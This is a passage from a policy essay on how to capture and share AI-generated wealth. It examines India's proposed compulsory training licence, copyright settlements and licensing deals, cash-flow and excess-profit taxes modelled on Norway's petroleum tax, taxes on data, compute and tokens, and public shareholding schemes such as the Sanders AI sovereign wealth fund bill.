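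India has proposed going further, with a mandatory licence. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that a committee led by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade rejected both free use and purely voluntary licensing in a working paper published on December 8, 2025. Under the plan, as summarised in the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rights holders couldn't opt out. Once a developer began earning money from a model, it would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Developers would fill in a form describing their datasets, and CRCAT would pay creators, including those who don't belong to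 a collecting society. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, the royalties would also apply retrospectively.

This design avoids several of the public data trust's problems. Developers pay based on revenue rather than copies, so it doesn't matter that they copied the data years ago. Nobody can defect, and CRCAT doesn't have to verify every page in a dataset to know what it should collect.

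The main weakness of India's plan is that its percentage charge would apply to worldwide sales, so a developer would owe it on a subscription sold in Brazil. At 1%, India alone would collect about $1.1 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic. If twenty countries copied the plan at 2% each, developers would owe 40% of their revenue. Charging only on Indian sales would avoid this but raise far less.

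Critics in India object to other parts of the plan. The Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) argues that no single body can find the right rate without a market. It calls CRCAT a monopsony because creators could sell training rights to no one else. It also doubts that the money would reach creators, pointing to a labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees, roughly $600 million, sat undistributed. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* expects years of litigation over rates and objects that a compulsory royalty would override the wishes of authors who chose open licences. CRCAT might sort works into high, medium and low categories by market share or audience, which would favour film studios over poets.

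The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had fallen silent without publishing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has weakened the argument for paying for training data at all. In July it refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by ANI, an Indian news agency. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, India's narrower equivalent of fair use, and said that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from many sources. That is a good argument against separate licences, but not against the committee's proposal for a single licence covering everything. The case continues,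 and in November OpenAI argued that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad (Business Standard, *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad*, 2026).

### Levies on blank tapes

Compulsory payments of this kind date back to at least 1965, when West Germany introduced a charge on recording equipment because songwriters couldn't sue every household that taped records. Many other countries followed with levies on equipment or blank media. Chan and colleagues cite Canada's charge on blank cassettes and CDs, whose proceeds go to musicians and others in the music business. The collecting body divides the money using samples of sales and radio play, so nobody has to prove that a particular person copied a particular song.

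The levies show that countries can run a rough system of payment for decades without tracing individual copies. They also show the risk of tying a payment to one technology. Canada's levy raised C$38 million in 2004 but under C$3 million in 2016, because people had stopped buying blank CDs and courts had refused to extend the charge to digital music players. Vipra's charge per gigabyte of training data has the same weakness, and a percentage of revenue would last longer.

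Levies also make people pay for things they don't do. A dentist who buys blank CDs to store X-rays pays songwriters through the levy on CDs, and a hospital that uses AI only to read scans would also pay novelists under a broad AI levy.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Wikimedia Foundation charges for AI use without restricting access to its articles, which stay free. Since 2021 it has sold large users a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies the articles faster and in a more convenient format, with reliable updates, so customers don't have to crawl the site. Google was one of the first customers, and by January 2026 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were also buying.

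Because anyone can still copy Wikipedia's articles, Wikimedia can't charge much more for its paid data service than a developer would save by not crawling. The service brought in $3.2 million in the 2022–23 financial year, under 2% of the foundation's income. It has more customers now, but the same limit applies. The money helps to pay for servers and staff, and the volunteers who write the articles get none of it. On Ostrom's reasoning, developers owe a commons little more than its upkeep, so these payments come fairly close to what they owe, though they would be a very poor way to share an AI windfall.

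### What developers have paid

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 to the $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic earns $1.5 billion in about eight days at its third-quarter rate. Authors and publishers had claimed their money for about 91% of the books. The judge awarded the lawyers a little over $101 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), which leaves around $2,900 per book. Many authors have to share that with their publishers.

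Anthropic agreed to pay the $3,000 per book for piracy, though the figure is often treated as the price of training on a book. The court had just ruled in Anthropic's favor on training, but the company settled because a trial over the pirated library could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The same ruling lets a developer buy a printed book, scan it and train on it. Buying 7 million books at $20 each would cost $140 million, compared with $21 billion at the settlement's rate.

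The settlement also left out most of the pirated collection, partly because it contained many duplicates and partly because a book qualified only if someone had registered its copyright in the United States in time, which many foreign authors never do.

Voluntary deals are a better guide to what training data is worth to developers, although many also include the right to show users current articles, and some probably help the developer avoid a lawsuit. In 2024, News Corp agreed to a deal with OpenAI that *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. HarperCollins, also part of News Corp, offered $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, for a three-year licence. Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year.

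Prices per word differ enormously. The K2 Team trained its models on about 9 trillion human-written words. If a book has 100,000 words, and Reddit's roughly 17 billion posts and comments average 30 words each, buying the whole training set at these rates would cost the following.

| Agreement | Price per 1,000 words | Cost of 9 trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $30 | $270 billion, once |
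| HarperCollins | $50 | $450 billion for three years |
| Google and Reddit | $0.12 | $1.1 billion a year |

Licensing the whole web at book prices would cost two and a half times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, and three times as much as commissioning the text from scratch at $10 per 1,000 words. No developer could pay that, but every developer of any size could afford Reddit's rate, which would come to about 1% of the same annual revenue.

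Low prices would also mean tiny payments. At Reddit's rate, someone who had written a million words online, the length of ten long books, would earn $118 a year. Reddit's users earn nothing, because the platform sells access to their posts and keeps the money.

### The dispute over paying

Supporters of licensing say that people will write less if AI takes their readers and nobody pays them. The decline of Stack Overflow makes this plausible, although its contributors were never paid, so money might not bring them back. The argument is stronger for journalism, because reporters need salaries. But payments for old articles fund new ones only if publishers spend the money that way, so a licence meant to support new work should pay for a continuing supply of articles.

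Even when developers pay for licences, the sums may be too small to matter. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year, or half a percent of News Corp's revenue. That would pay for 500 reporters at $100,000 each, which is useful but wouldn't save a newspaper whose readers had moved to chatbots. News Corp also got one of the best deals of any publisher. A local paper has less to offer, and a blogger has too little to make negotiating worthwhile for a developer.

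The main fairness objection to licensing is that it pays people in proportion to the rights they control, which depends on contracts as much as on who did the work. A compulsory licence could include everyone, but if it pays by market share, most of the money will still go to large publishers, studios and record companies. The cost of making small payments also favours large rights holders, since sending somebody $2 can easily cost more than $2.

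Opponents also say that licences would make AI more expensive, since developers would pass much of the cost on to customers, as they would with a fee per word. The form of the fee also affects competition. With a flat price per book, a start-up pays as much as Google, which could protect incumbents (see the section on the concentration of power). With a share of revenue, a start-up pays very little until it has customers.

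Data Leverage Newsletter argues that developers should want stricter rules because they also sell text, and rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. In its example, an American developer stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper copy. A law that protected both writers and models might cost the developer $2 billion for past data and $1 billion for the next year's, leaving it $2 billion better off. The logic is sound, but the example assumes that the law would stop the copying. Some of the closest rivals are in China, where an American law would be hard to enforce, and their models could still undercut the developer after it had paid the $3 billion.

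## Taxes on AI rents

A government can tax AI wealth without working out what anyone's web page was worth. It may also need new revenue if AI replaces many workers, because most governments depend heavily on taxing wages. The United States expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. The difficulty is taxing economic rent without also taxing the normal return that investors need.

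### How a cash-flow tax works

An ordinary profits tax can stop a worthwhile project. Suppose investors need a return of 10%, and a project costs 100 and returns 110 next year. A 50% tax on the profit of 10 takes 5 and leaves the investors with a return of 5%, so they put their money elsewhere.

A cash-flow tax avoids this. Firms pay tax on their receipts minus all their spending, and they deduct investments immediately but can't deduct interest. If a firm spends more than it earns in a year, the government pays it the tax value of the difference. At a 50% rate, two projects that each cost 100 would fare like this:

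| | Project returning 110 | Project returning 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays the firm this year | 50 | 50 |
| Firm pays the government next year | 55 | 110 |
| Next year's payment in today's money | 50 | 100 |
| **Net tax in today's money** | **0** | **50** |

The first project earns only a normal return and pays no net tax. The second returns 220 next year, which is worth 200 today, so it earns a rent worth 100 today, and the government gets half of that rent. In effect, the government puts up half the money for each project and takes half the proceeds. Investors in the first project put in 50 and get 55 back, so they still earn their 10%.

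The arithmetic works for any tax rate below 100%, but a very high rate makes managers careless about spending. At 90%, a company jet costs shareholders only a tenth of its price after tax.

The American corporate tax already has some of these features. Companies can deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the year they buy them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite official estimates that the tax rate on new equipment earning just a normal return will be around 6%. For rents and income from existing assets, they assume that the richest fifth of households pay about 28%, counting both the corporate tax and the tax on capital gains. But American companies can deduct much of their interest, and they get no refund when they make a loss.

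### Ten developers and one winner

The missing refund matters a great deal in an industry where most entrants may fail. Suppose ten developers each spend 100 on a model. Nine get nothing back, and the tenth earns 1,100 a year later. Together they spent 1,000 and received 1,100, which is only a normal return. But anyone looking only at the winner would see 100 turned into 1,100 and would probably call most of that an AI windfall.

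If the government taxes half of the winner's profit of 1,000 and gives the losers nothing, the ten developers end up with 600 for the 1,000 they spent. Anyone who expects this will stay out of the industry. With a proper cash-flow tax, the government pays each developer 50 at the start, or 500 in total, and collects 550 from the winner a year later. The developers still make 10% on their own money. The government also makes only 10% on its 500, because there was no rent to collect. If the winner had earned 2,200, the government's share would have been worth 500 more in present value than it paid out.

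Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that it is hard in practice for a tax to treat gains and losses alike. OpenAI, for example, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that is a fair guide to its cash flow, a 50% tax of this kind would have required the government to pay it about $5.5 billion for that quarter. Few politicians could defend that as a way of sharing AI wealth. Refunds would also attract people who set up fake start-ups to collect them.

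Governments could instead let firms carry their losses forward, with interest, and deduct them from later profits. That would be nearly as good for OpenAI if it eventually earns enough profit. It would not help the nine failed developers unless a profitable firm could buy them and use their losses.

Existing developers pose another problem because they invested heavily before any such tax began. If the tax covered the income from those investments, the government would take half of the proceeds without having paid half of the cost. Taxing that income couldn't discourage spending that had already happened, so in theory it is a very efficient way to raise money. But investors would wonder when the government might do it again, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing wealth impractical.

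### Fixed factors and unique datasets

A government could avoid much of this by taxing what economists call fixed factors, which are things whose supply doesn't depend on investment. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, the rare earths used in computer hardware, and perhaps "certain unique datasets that cannot be replicated".

Their Proposition 5 describes an economy in which AI has replaced labour, so all income comes from fixed factors, such as land, and from capital that people can build more of. In theory, an extremely high tax on consumption could make everyone equally well off, but people would evade it, which limits how high the government can set it. Once the tax reaches that limit, the government should raise the tax on fixed factors until people who own more of them are no better off, on average, than people who own less. It can tax them that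 heavily because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land.

Sometimes the tax office can't separate rent from the return on capital, as when an AI developer's profit includes both rent and a return on servers. Korinek and Lockwood show that the best single rate on both is then higher than it would be for capital alone, because the rent doesn't shrink when taxed. The more unequally people own the fixed factor that earns the rent, the higher the rate should be. The tax would still discourage some useful investment.

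They also warn against mistaking ordinary capital for a fixed factor. The known deposits of a rare earth look fixed until someone explores for more, and heavy taxes would stop that exploration. A high profit may also be the reward for an earlier risk, as it was for the winner among the ten developers.

Very little training data is both fixed and exclusive. Old public text isn't exclusive, and chat logs keep growing, so a tax on chat logs would partly tax the work of making a product people like. The best candidate is probably the exclusive records that already exist when a government announces the tax, because developers couldn't go back and collect fewer of them. But nobody knows what those records are worth, and they go out of date.

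### Norway's petroleum tax

Norway has shown that a government can collect a very large share of a rent for decades without driving the industry away. Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* sets out the rates and rules. Oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and then a special tax of 71.8% on what is left, so a company with a profit of 100 pays 22 and then 56, or 78 in total. The state expected about 374 billion kroner from these taxes in 2025, roughly $37 billion, or $6,600 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

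Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax, so companies deduct their investments immediately but can't deduct financing costs. If a company makes a loss, the state repays 71.8% of it the following year. Under the ordinary company tax, companies have to spread the deduction for an investment over six years and can only carry losses forward, so the refund falls short of the full 78%. EY (2021), describing the proposed rules, noted that companies would carry the other 6.2% forward without interest.

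So a company that spends 100 on a dry well gets 71.8 back within about a year. Norwegians accept this because the state takes an even larger share of the successful wells. But the rules haven't always been neutral. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124 from the special tax base for every 100 they invested, which amounted to a subsidy.

Copying this for AI would be difficult, partly because a model, unlike an oil field, isn't tied to one place. A developer can transfer the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay it a licence fee that uses up most of the profit. Norway has a similar problem when companies sell oil to their own affiliates, and it solves it by setting official prices based on the market. Those prices are fairly easy to find because oil from one field is much like oil from another, but nobody knows the market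 price of the exclusive rights to a model such as Claude.

Norway also requires a licence to drill for oil, so it can pay refunds without worrying much about fake oil companies claiming them. AI developers don't need a licence, and a government that introduced one to make the tax work could end up protecting existing licence holders from new competitors.

Finally, petroleum has a known owner. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* says the resources "belong to society as a whole". The Norwegian state takes a large share of the profits because it owns what the companies are selling. A government can tax income from something it doesn't own, but a 78% rate is much easier to defend when it is the owner.

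Governments can avoid the problem of location by taxing companies where their customers are. Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed this in 2016, with a cash-flow tax that would have covered imports and exempted exports. A company could not have lowered the tax on its American sales by moving a patent or a model abroad. Companies could have carried losses forward with interest. Retailers that relied on imports fought the plan, and Republican leaders dropped it in 2017.

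### Five things to tax

Most proposals for taxing AI choose something easier to count than rent.

| Tax base | What it hits | How to avoid it | Rent or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes of training data | The volume of data, whatever its value | Use less data, or train abroad | Use |
| Compute | Owning chips or running them | More efficient models, data centres abroad | Mostly use |
| Tokens sold | AI output | Run an open model on one's own computer | Use |
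| Revenue | All AI sales, even at a loss | Bundle AI with other products | Use |
| Excess profit | Profit above a set return | Shift profits abroad, inflate costs | Rent, but also quasi-rent unless losses count |

#### Data

*Taxing Data* (Marian 2022) proposes taxing data by the gigabyte because a single record has no sensible price. The tax would apply to everything people and firms upload and download, above an allowance large enough to exempt nearly everyone but heavy commercial users. Google would owe Spain tax on data it sent to a phone there, wherever it declared its profits. This makes the tax hard to escape, but it falls on internet traffic and has little to do with AI training. Stored as plain text, the K2 Team's 22 trillion tokens would take up about 88,000 gigabytes, about as much as the 29,000 hours of high-definition video that Netflix's subscribers watch in roughly five seconds.

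Vipra's version would apply only to training data. To raise $1 billion from a model like the K2 Team's, the rate would have to exceed $11,000 per gigabyte. The developer of an image generator trained on five billion pictures of 100 kilobytes each would then owe nearly $6 billion, however little the generator earned. The charge would also favour English. A Hindi letter usually takes up three times as much storage as an English one, so a developer trying to save money would drop Hindi text first.

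#### Compute

Computing power is a better measure of how much a developer is doing, and chips are fairly easy to count. But a tax on chips takes the same amount from a project whether or not it earns rent. If a 5% charge raised the cost of the two projects above from 100 to 105, the one returning 110 would no longer be worthwhile, while the one returning 220 would go ahead and pay only 5. Korinek and Lockwood therefore class compute taxes as taxes on ordinary capital and would mostly avoid them for now. ITIF's *Taxing AI compute would be a mistake* (2026) adds that a compute tax would push investment abroad and slow adoption, especially by smaller firms.

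The case against a compute tax is weaker while chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia can make only 100 chips this year, at a cost of $20 each, and buyers will pay up to $100 for each. If the government charges buyers $10 per chip, Nvidia has to lower its price to $90 to sell them all, so the tax comes out of its rent. Once new factories open, the tax would start to raise what buyers pay for chips. A tax on chipmakers' excess profits would capture the same rent without raising chip prices.

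Governments can likewise tax either data centres or the land with the power supply to run them. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on new data centres in August, with draft legislation to follow in the autumn, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Wyden would also limit the tax benefits that data centres get. The Tax Foundation objects that delaying deductions for these investments would discourage some of them and raise little money in the long run, because companies would still get the deductions eventually. A land tax of the kind George wanted would fall on the owner of land with a good grid connection, and it wouldn't make a data centre more expensive to build.

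#### Tokens and revenue

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on AI output at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a developer that bills a dollar for tokens would pay the government ten cents. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would also get some revenue. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens from outside, apply a standard rate if that failed, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. Much of this checking seems unnecessary for a tax on the bill, since sales taxes already rely on invoices.

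Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers, because a tax on something firms use to make other things raises prices throughout the economy. The exemption makes sense, but it would leave most AI sales untaxed, because businesses are the main buyers. If a third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales are to consumers, a 10% tax on that third would raise about $3.6 billion a year worldwide, or 44 cents per person. Taxing sales to businesses as well would raise more, but firms could avoid the tax by running an open model on their own machines.

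A tax on all AI revenue would fall even on developers that are losing money, as a data trust's royalty would. European countries have taxed large technology platforms' revenue this way for years, at rates such as 2% in Britain and 3% in France. The United States sees these taxes as aimed at its companies. Canada abandoned its own tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

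An American bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would put an excise tax on major AI companies and spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax rate would rise automatically with unemployment. Linking the tax to unemployment fits the public's claim better than taxing data, since that claim rests mostly on people losing their work. But unemployment also rises in recessions that AI didn't cause, so the rate would go up while the companies' customers were cutting back.

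#### Excess profit

Excess profit is the only one of the five that targets rent. A government sets a normal return on a company's capital, perhaps 10%, and taxes whatever the company earns above it. The United States taxed excess profits at up to 95% during the Second World War. But if nine of ten developers fail, a tax that doesn't account for losses falls on the one that succeeds and ignores what the others lost.

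In 1997, Britain avoided discouraging investment by levying a one-off tax on past windfalls. Privatised utilities paid 23% of the difference between their value, calculated from their early profits, and the price at which the government had sold them. The tax raised £5.2 billion. Here too the public had once owned the asset and sold it too cheaply, whereas no government has ever owned Anthropic.

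### A tax on AI or a tax on capital

Dynan and colleagues do not reach a conclusion on special taxes for AI. They mention taxes on compute, on digital firms' data and on AI use, and say supporters seem to want to tax a sector that may become a large part of the economy, or in some cases to slow it down. Their final list of possible policies includes higher taxes on capital and some public ownership of businesses, but no tax specific to AI. When they discuss proposals for AI firms to pay taxes in shares, they call defining an AI firm a "daunting challenge." Any special tax would face the same problem. Google would have to separate its AI profits from its advertising profits, and a bank that trained its own model might not know whether it was an AI company.

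Dynan and colleagues show how much the general tax on capital could matter. In their most extreme scenario, AI raises American output by 35% over 30 years and all of the gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Federal debt would then be 49 percentage points lower than the 175% of annual output in official forecasts. If the gain were split between capital and labour and taxed at 25.9%, the average rate those households now pay, debt would be 94 points lower. The difference arises because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only 15% on the extra capital income. They also warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment, and would raise less if other countries kept theirs low.

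Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, use these results to argue against special taxes on AI. Such a tax can raise money or slow AI, but it can't do both well, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax. They would rather raise taxes on company profits and capital gains, and end the rule that cancels the tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies.

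This seems right for a government that mainly wants revenue. Much of the rent from AI goes to chipmakers, owners of sites and highly paid researchers, and a tax on AI developers alone would miss them. Taxing capital gains would also reach Anthropic's early investors. It wouldn't separate rent from a normal return, but neither would a tax on tokens.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest another broad tax, on everything people consume, that comes closer to doing so. Someone with 100 to spend who faces a 25% consumption tax can buy goods worth 80, so the tax takes a fifth of whatever they spend, whether it came from wages, inherited wealth or rent. Savings go untaxed until their owner spends them, so the tax doesn't reduce the normal return. The government would also give everybody an equal payment, so people who spend little would receive more than they pay in tax.

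A consumption tax collects little from the richest people relative to their wealth, because they spend only a small part of it. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems produce nearly everything and their owners, or the systems themselves, reinvest nearly all of it. Consumption taxes would then raise very little, and the government would have to tax AI capital itself, including its normal return. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% of that capital a year, because people value consumption next year about 4% less than consumption now. A higher rate would give people more at first but slow the growth of what the government could tax later. Compute taxes would make much more sense in such an economy than they do today.

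### Vincent's commons-rent tax

In June 2026 Vincent proposed a tax meant to reach only the rent that comes from shared data. It would presume that any highly capable AI system making money owes a good part of its success to such data, unless the company could prove otherwise. It would work roughly like this:

1. Independent auditors measure how capable the system is, and the government sets a presumed share of its rent that came from shared data. Vincent suggests 50% as a starting point. More capable systems would need more evidence to reduce the tax.
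2. The company lists its training data and shows how it acquired each part, for example by buying a licence or from a data trust.
3. It shows how much it used each part and at what stage of training.
4. It runs experiments, such as training with a different mixture of data, to show which parts actually made the system more capable.
5. The auditors decide how much of the evidence to accept, and the tax authority lowers the bill accordingly.

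In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rent. Half of that, $5 billion, is presumed to come from shared data. If the company proves that half of the data that mattered was licensed or otherwise fairly obtained, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. If it could prove this for all of that data, it would owe almost nothing.

Vincent anticipates some obvious ways to avoid the tax. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the data behind the model that produced it, so a developer couldn't escape them by having an old model rewrite a web crawl. Auditors would look closely at licences between related companies. The tax would depend on where the customers are, so a company couldn't avoid it by training abroad. Companies could earn credits by supporting shared projects such as Wikipedia.

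The proposal gives developers a good reason to keep proper records, which would help with nearly every scheme for paying contributors. But the example takes the $10 billion in rent as given, and measuring rent is the hardest part. A government that could measure the rent could tax it without asking where the data came from.

How a company avoids the tax also determines who gets the money. Vincent doesn't set a tax rate, but at 40% the company in the example would owe $2 billion, all of which it could avoid with full proof. Licensing the whole web at the price Google pays Reddit would cost about $1.1 billion a year, so the company would buy the licences and save about $900 million. The public fund would get nothing, and most of the $1.1 billion would go to platforms and publishers. That might satisfy people who think developers should pay for data, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted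 the general public to have a share.

### Whether capability shows dependence on shared data

Vincent is surely right that today's leading models couldn't exist without a huge amount of human writing. This supports presuming that shared data contributed to each of them, but it doesn't show that shared data contributed more to the better models.

Developers often improve a model without using more shared data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula that predicts a language model's errors from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. By that formula, a developer could halve the training text and get the same result by making the model about five times as large, which would take about two and a half times as much computing. Two equally capable models can therefore depend on very different amounts of shared text.

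AlphaZero, a program DeepMind built in 2017, is a more extreme case. It started with only the rules of chess and Go and learned to play both better than any human by playing against itself. It could do little else, and language models can't yet learn from scratch that way. But as developers rely more on training with problems whose answers can be checked, a growing part of what a model can do may come from computing power and training methods. Vincent admits that capability might eventually stop depending on shared data.

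The experiments in the fourth step are meant to correct for this, but they compare different kinds of data rather than data and computing, so they couldn't show whether 50% was the right share. A flat tax on AI rent at half the rate would raise the same amount from a company that proved nothing, and nobody would have to measure how capable its model was.

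## Public shareholding in AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have made little or no profit for a government to tax, but together they are worth about $3 trillion. Some people therefore want AI companies to give the public shares instead of cash. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, wherever it earns them, so moving profits to a low-tax country wouldn't shrink the public's part. A company can also issue shares even if it has no cash. And ordinary shares usually carry votes, which some supporters want at least as much as the income.

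The drawback of public shareholding is that a share covers everything a company owns, and only some of that comes from economic rent. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November. If the government had taken half of Anthropic's stock a week later, it would have taken half of that cash, which investors had just paid.

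### A one-time tax paid in shares

The fullest academic case for this comes from two American law professors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, proposed in 2025 that every company that owns generative AI should hand over part of its equity once. They think this would help with four harms:

1. Developers copied millions of works without permission. Shared ownership would compensate the authors, along with everyone else whose data the developers collected.
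2. AI may put many people out of work. Those people would get part of the profits from the technology that replaced them.
3. AI systems can repeat or worsen the prejudices in their training data. Public shareholders could press companies to fix this.
4. A few companies and their investors may become enormously rich. The tax would spread some of that wealth.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think licences and cash taxes each leave too much out, though they reject neither. A licence pays rights holders, so a songwriter might get something while a sound engineer or a truck driver who loses a job to AI gets nothing. Much of the training text also came from ordinary users of sites such as Reddit, and no register connects those people to their posts. Income taxes miss companies that lose money for years while they grow, and even profitable companies can pay very little. They note that Tesla paid almost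 no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. An excise tax on data or sales would reach loss-making companies, but it wouldn't give the public a vote in company decisions.

Under the proposal, politicians would set the rate, but it should be too low to give the government control. The new shares could be the same types a company already has, shares only in a separate company that holds its AI business, or a special type with terms set by law, such as a seat on the board. Congress could give the shares directly to the public, but most small shareholders never vote, so a public fund would have more influence. American public pension funds already manage $5.3 trillion, much of it in shares. There is also a small precedent for paying victims in stock. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people suing Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, a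 23% stake in it.

The tax Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose has less of a timing advantage over an income tax than they claim. They say it has no time lag, because a company pays it before making a profit. But they don't want the fund to sell its shares, so the public would get cash only when companies paid dividends, which usually requires profits. The fund could borrow against its shares in the meantime, but it would then owe interest and would be in trouble if share prices fell.

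A small public stake also brings little voting power if a company's founders have kept control. According to Zinner, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, in a class with no general vote. If the public held 10% of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it could ask questions and propose resolutions, but the founders could always outvote it. A board seat guaranteed by law would probably give the public more influence.

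### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* uses the same basic method with a much higher rate. Its main provisions are:

- **Who pays.** The tax covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics.
- **What they pay.** Each company issues new shares until the government holds half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million.
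- **Separation.** Within 90 days, a company has to split its AI business from everything else it does.
- **Control.** A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI votes the shares and puts representatives on company boards.
- **Payout.** Congress may spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

The separation rule would bar an AI company from lending to a business outside AI, sharing directors with one, forming a joint venture with one or belonging to one. Google would have to separate its AI from its search engine, although AI now writes many of the search engine's answers. Read literally, the rule would also make Google and Amazon give up their stakes in Anthropic.

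The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House draw up. No more than four could belong to the same party. Five seats would be reserved for people who represent labour or public safety, or who have experience of large investment funds, AI or privacy. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

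Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026. It went to committee the same day and was still there in mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it has not been enacted when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

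### Where $1,000 a year would come from

To pay everyone in America about $1,000 a year, the fund would need $350 billion annually, or 5% of its estimated value of $7 trillion. That estimate is based on the shares' prices in June, but the bill bars any payment that would require selling them. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable yet.

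If the government owned half of these companies, they would have to pay out twice as much as it needed, because the other shareholders would get the same dividend per share. The total would be $700 billion a year, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. Anthropic would have to pay about $88 billion of that each year, based on its value after the first day of trading. Its revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, and it is expected to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a public company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

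A later Congress could let the fund sell shares instead. To raise $350 billion a year, the fund would have to sell nearly three times as much stock annually as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in November, in the biggest share offering ever. The fund would also shrink if its remaining shares rose in value by less than 5% a year.

The payment would rise and fall with share prices too. Nvidia's value has fallen from a peak of $6 trillion to $3.6 trillion now. A fall of that size in one company would take $1.2 trillion off the fund and about $175 off each person's yearly payment. Bernie Sanders's Senate office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but families who had come to rely on the $1,000 would still receive less.

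The bill itself would probably lower share prices. Doubling the number of shares halves the value of each one, even if the company's total value stays the same. If investors expected the new directors to accept lower profits, the total value would fall too. Each 10% fall in value would cut the annual payment by about $100.

### A tax on knowledge that also covers robots

The bill rests on the idea that AI was built from everyone's knowledge and creative work. Whatever its merits (see the section on contribution), that argument applies best to companies that train models on such material, but the tax also covers many others. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. (The payment would actually be $1,000 a year.) Dell sells the servers on which other firms train models, and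 a company that makes warehouse robots may not have used any such material.

The tax also doesn't depend on how a developer got its data. A developer that had licensed every word would owe half its stock, just as one that had used pirated books would. A developer whose models all took fewer than 10^25 operations to train would owe nothing for selling them, even if it had used pirated books.

A better argument for including chipmakers is that much of the economic rent in AI goes to them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would also tax suppliers that get a large enough part of their revenue from AI companies. But if the purpose is to collect rent, it is strange to take half of every company, because Nvidia earns a great deal of rent while a data-centre operator in a competitive market may earn none.

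The $200 million threshold also gives a start-up's owners a reason to limit its growth or sell it. Suppose a start-up is worth $4 billion and has receipts of $199 million. If it signs one more contract for $2 million, its owners lose $2 billion. They would do better to turn the customer away, or to sell the company to a larger one for cash just before it reached the threshold. Such sales would leave fewer independent developers, although fair competition is one of the commission's goals. A rate that rose gradually with size would avoid most of these problems, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz allow for one.

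### The effect on new investment

Korinek and Lockwood object to surprise taxes on wealth because investors would expect another. The same objection applies to a one-time tax on shares, since investors who saw the government take half of one industry might expect it to take half of the next.

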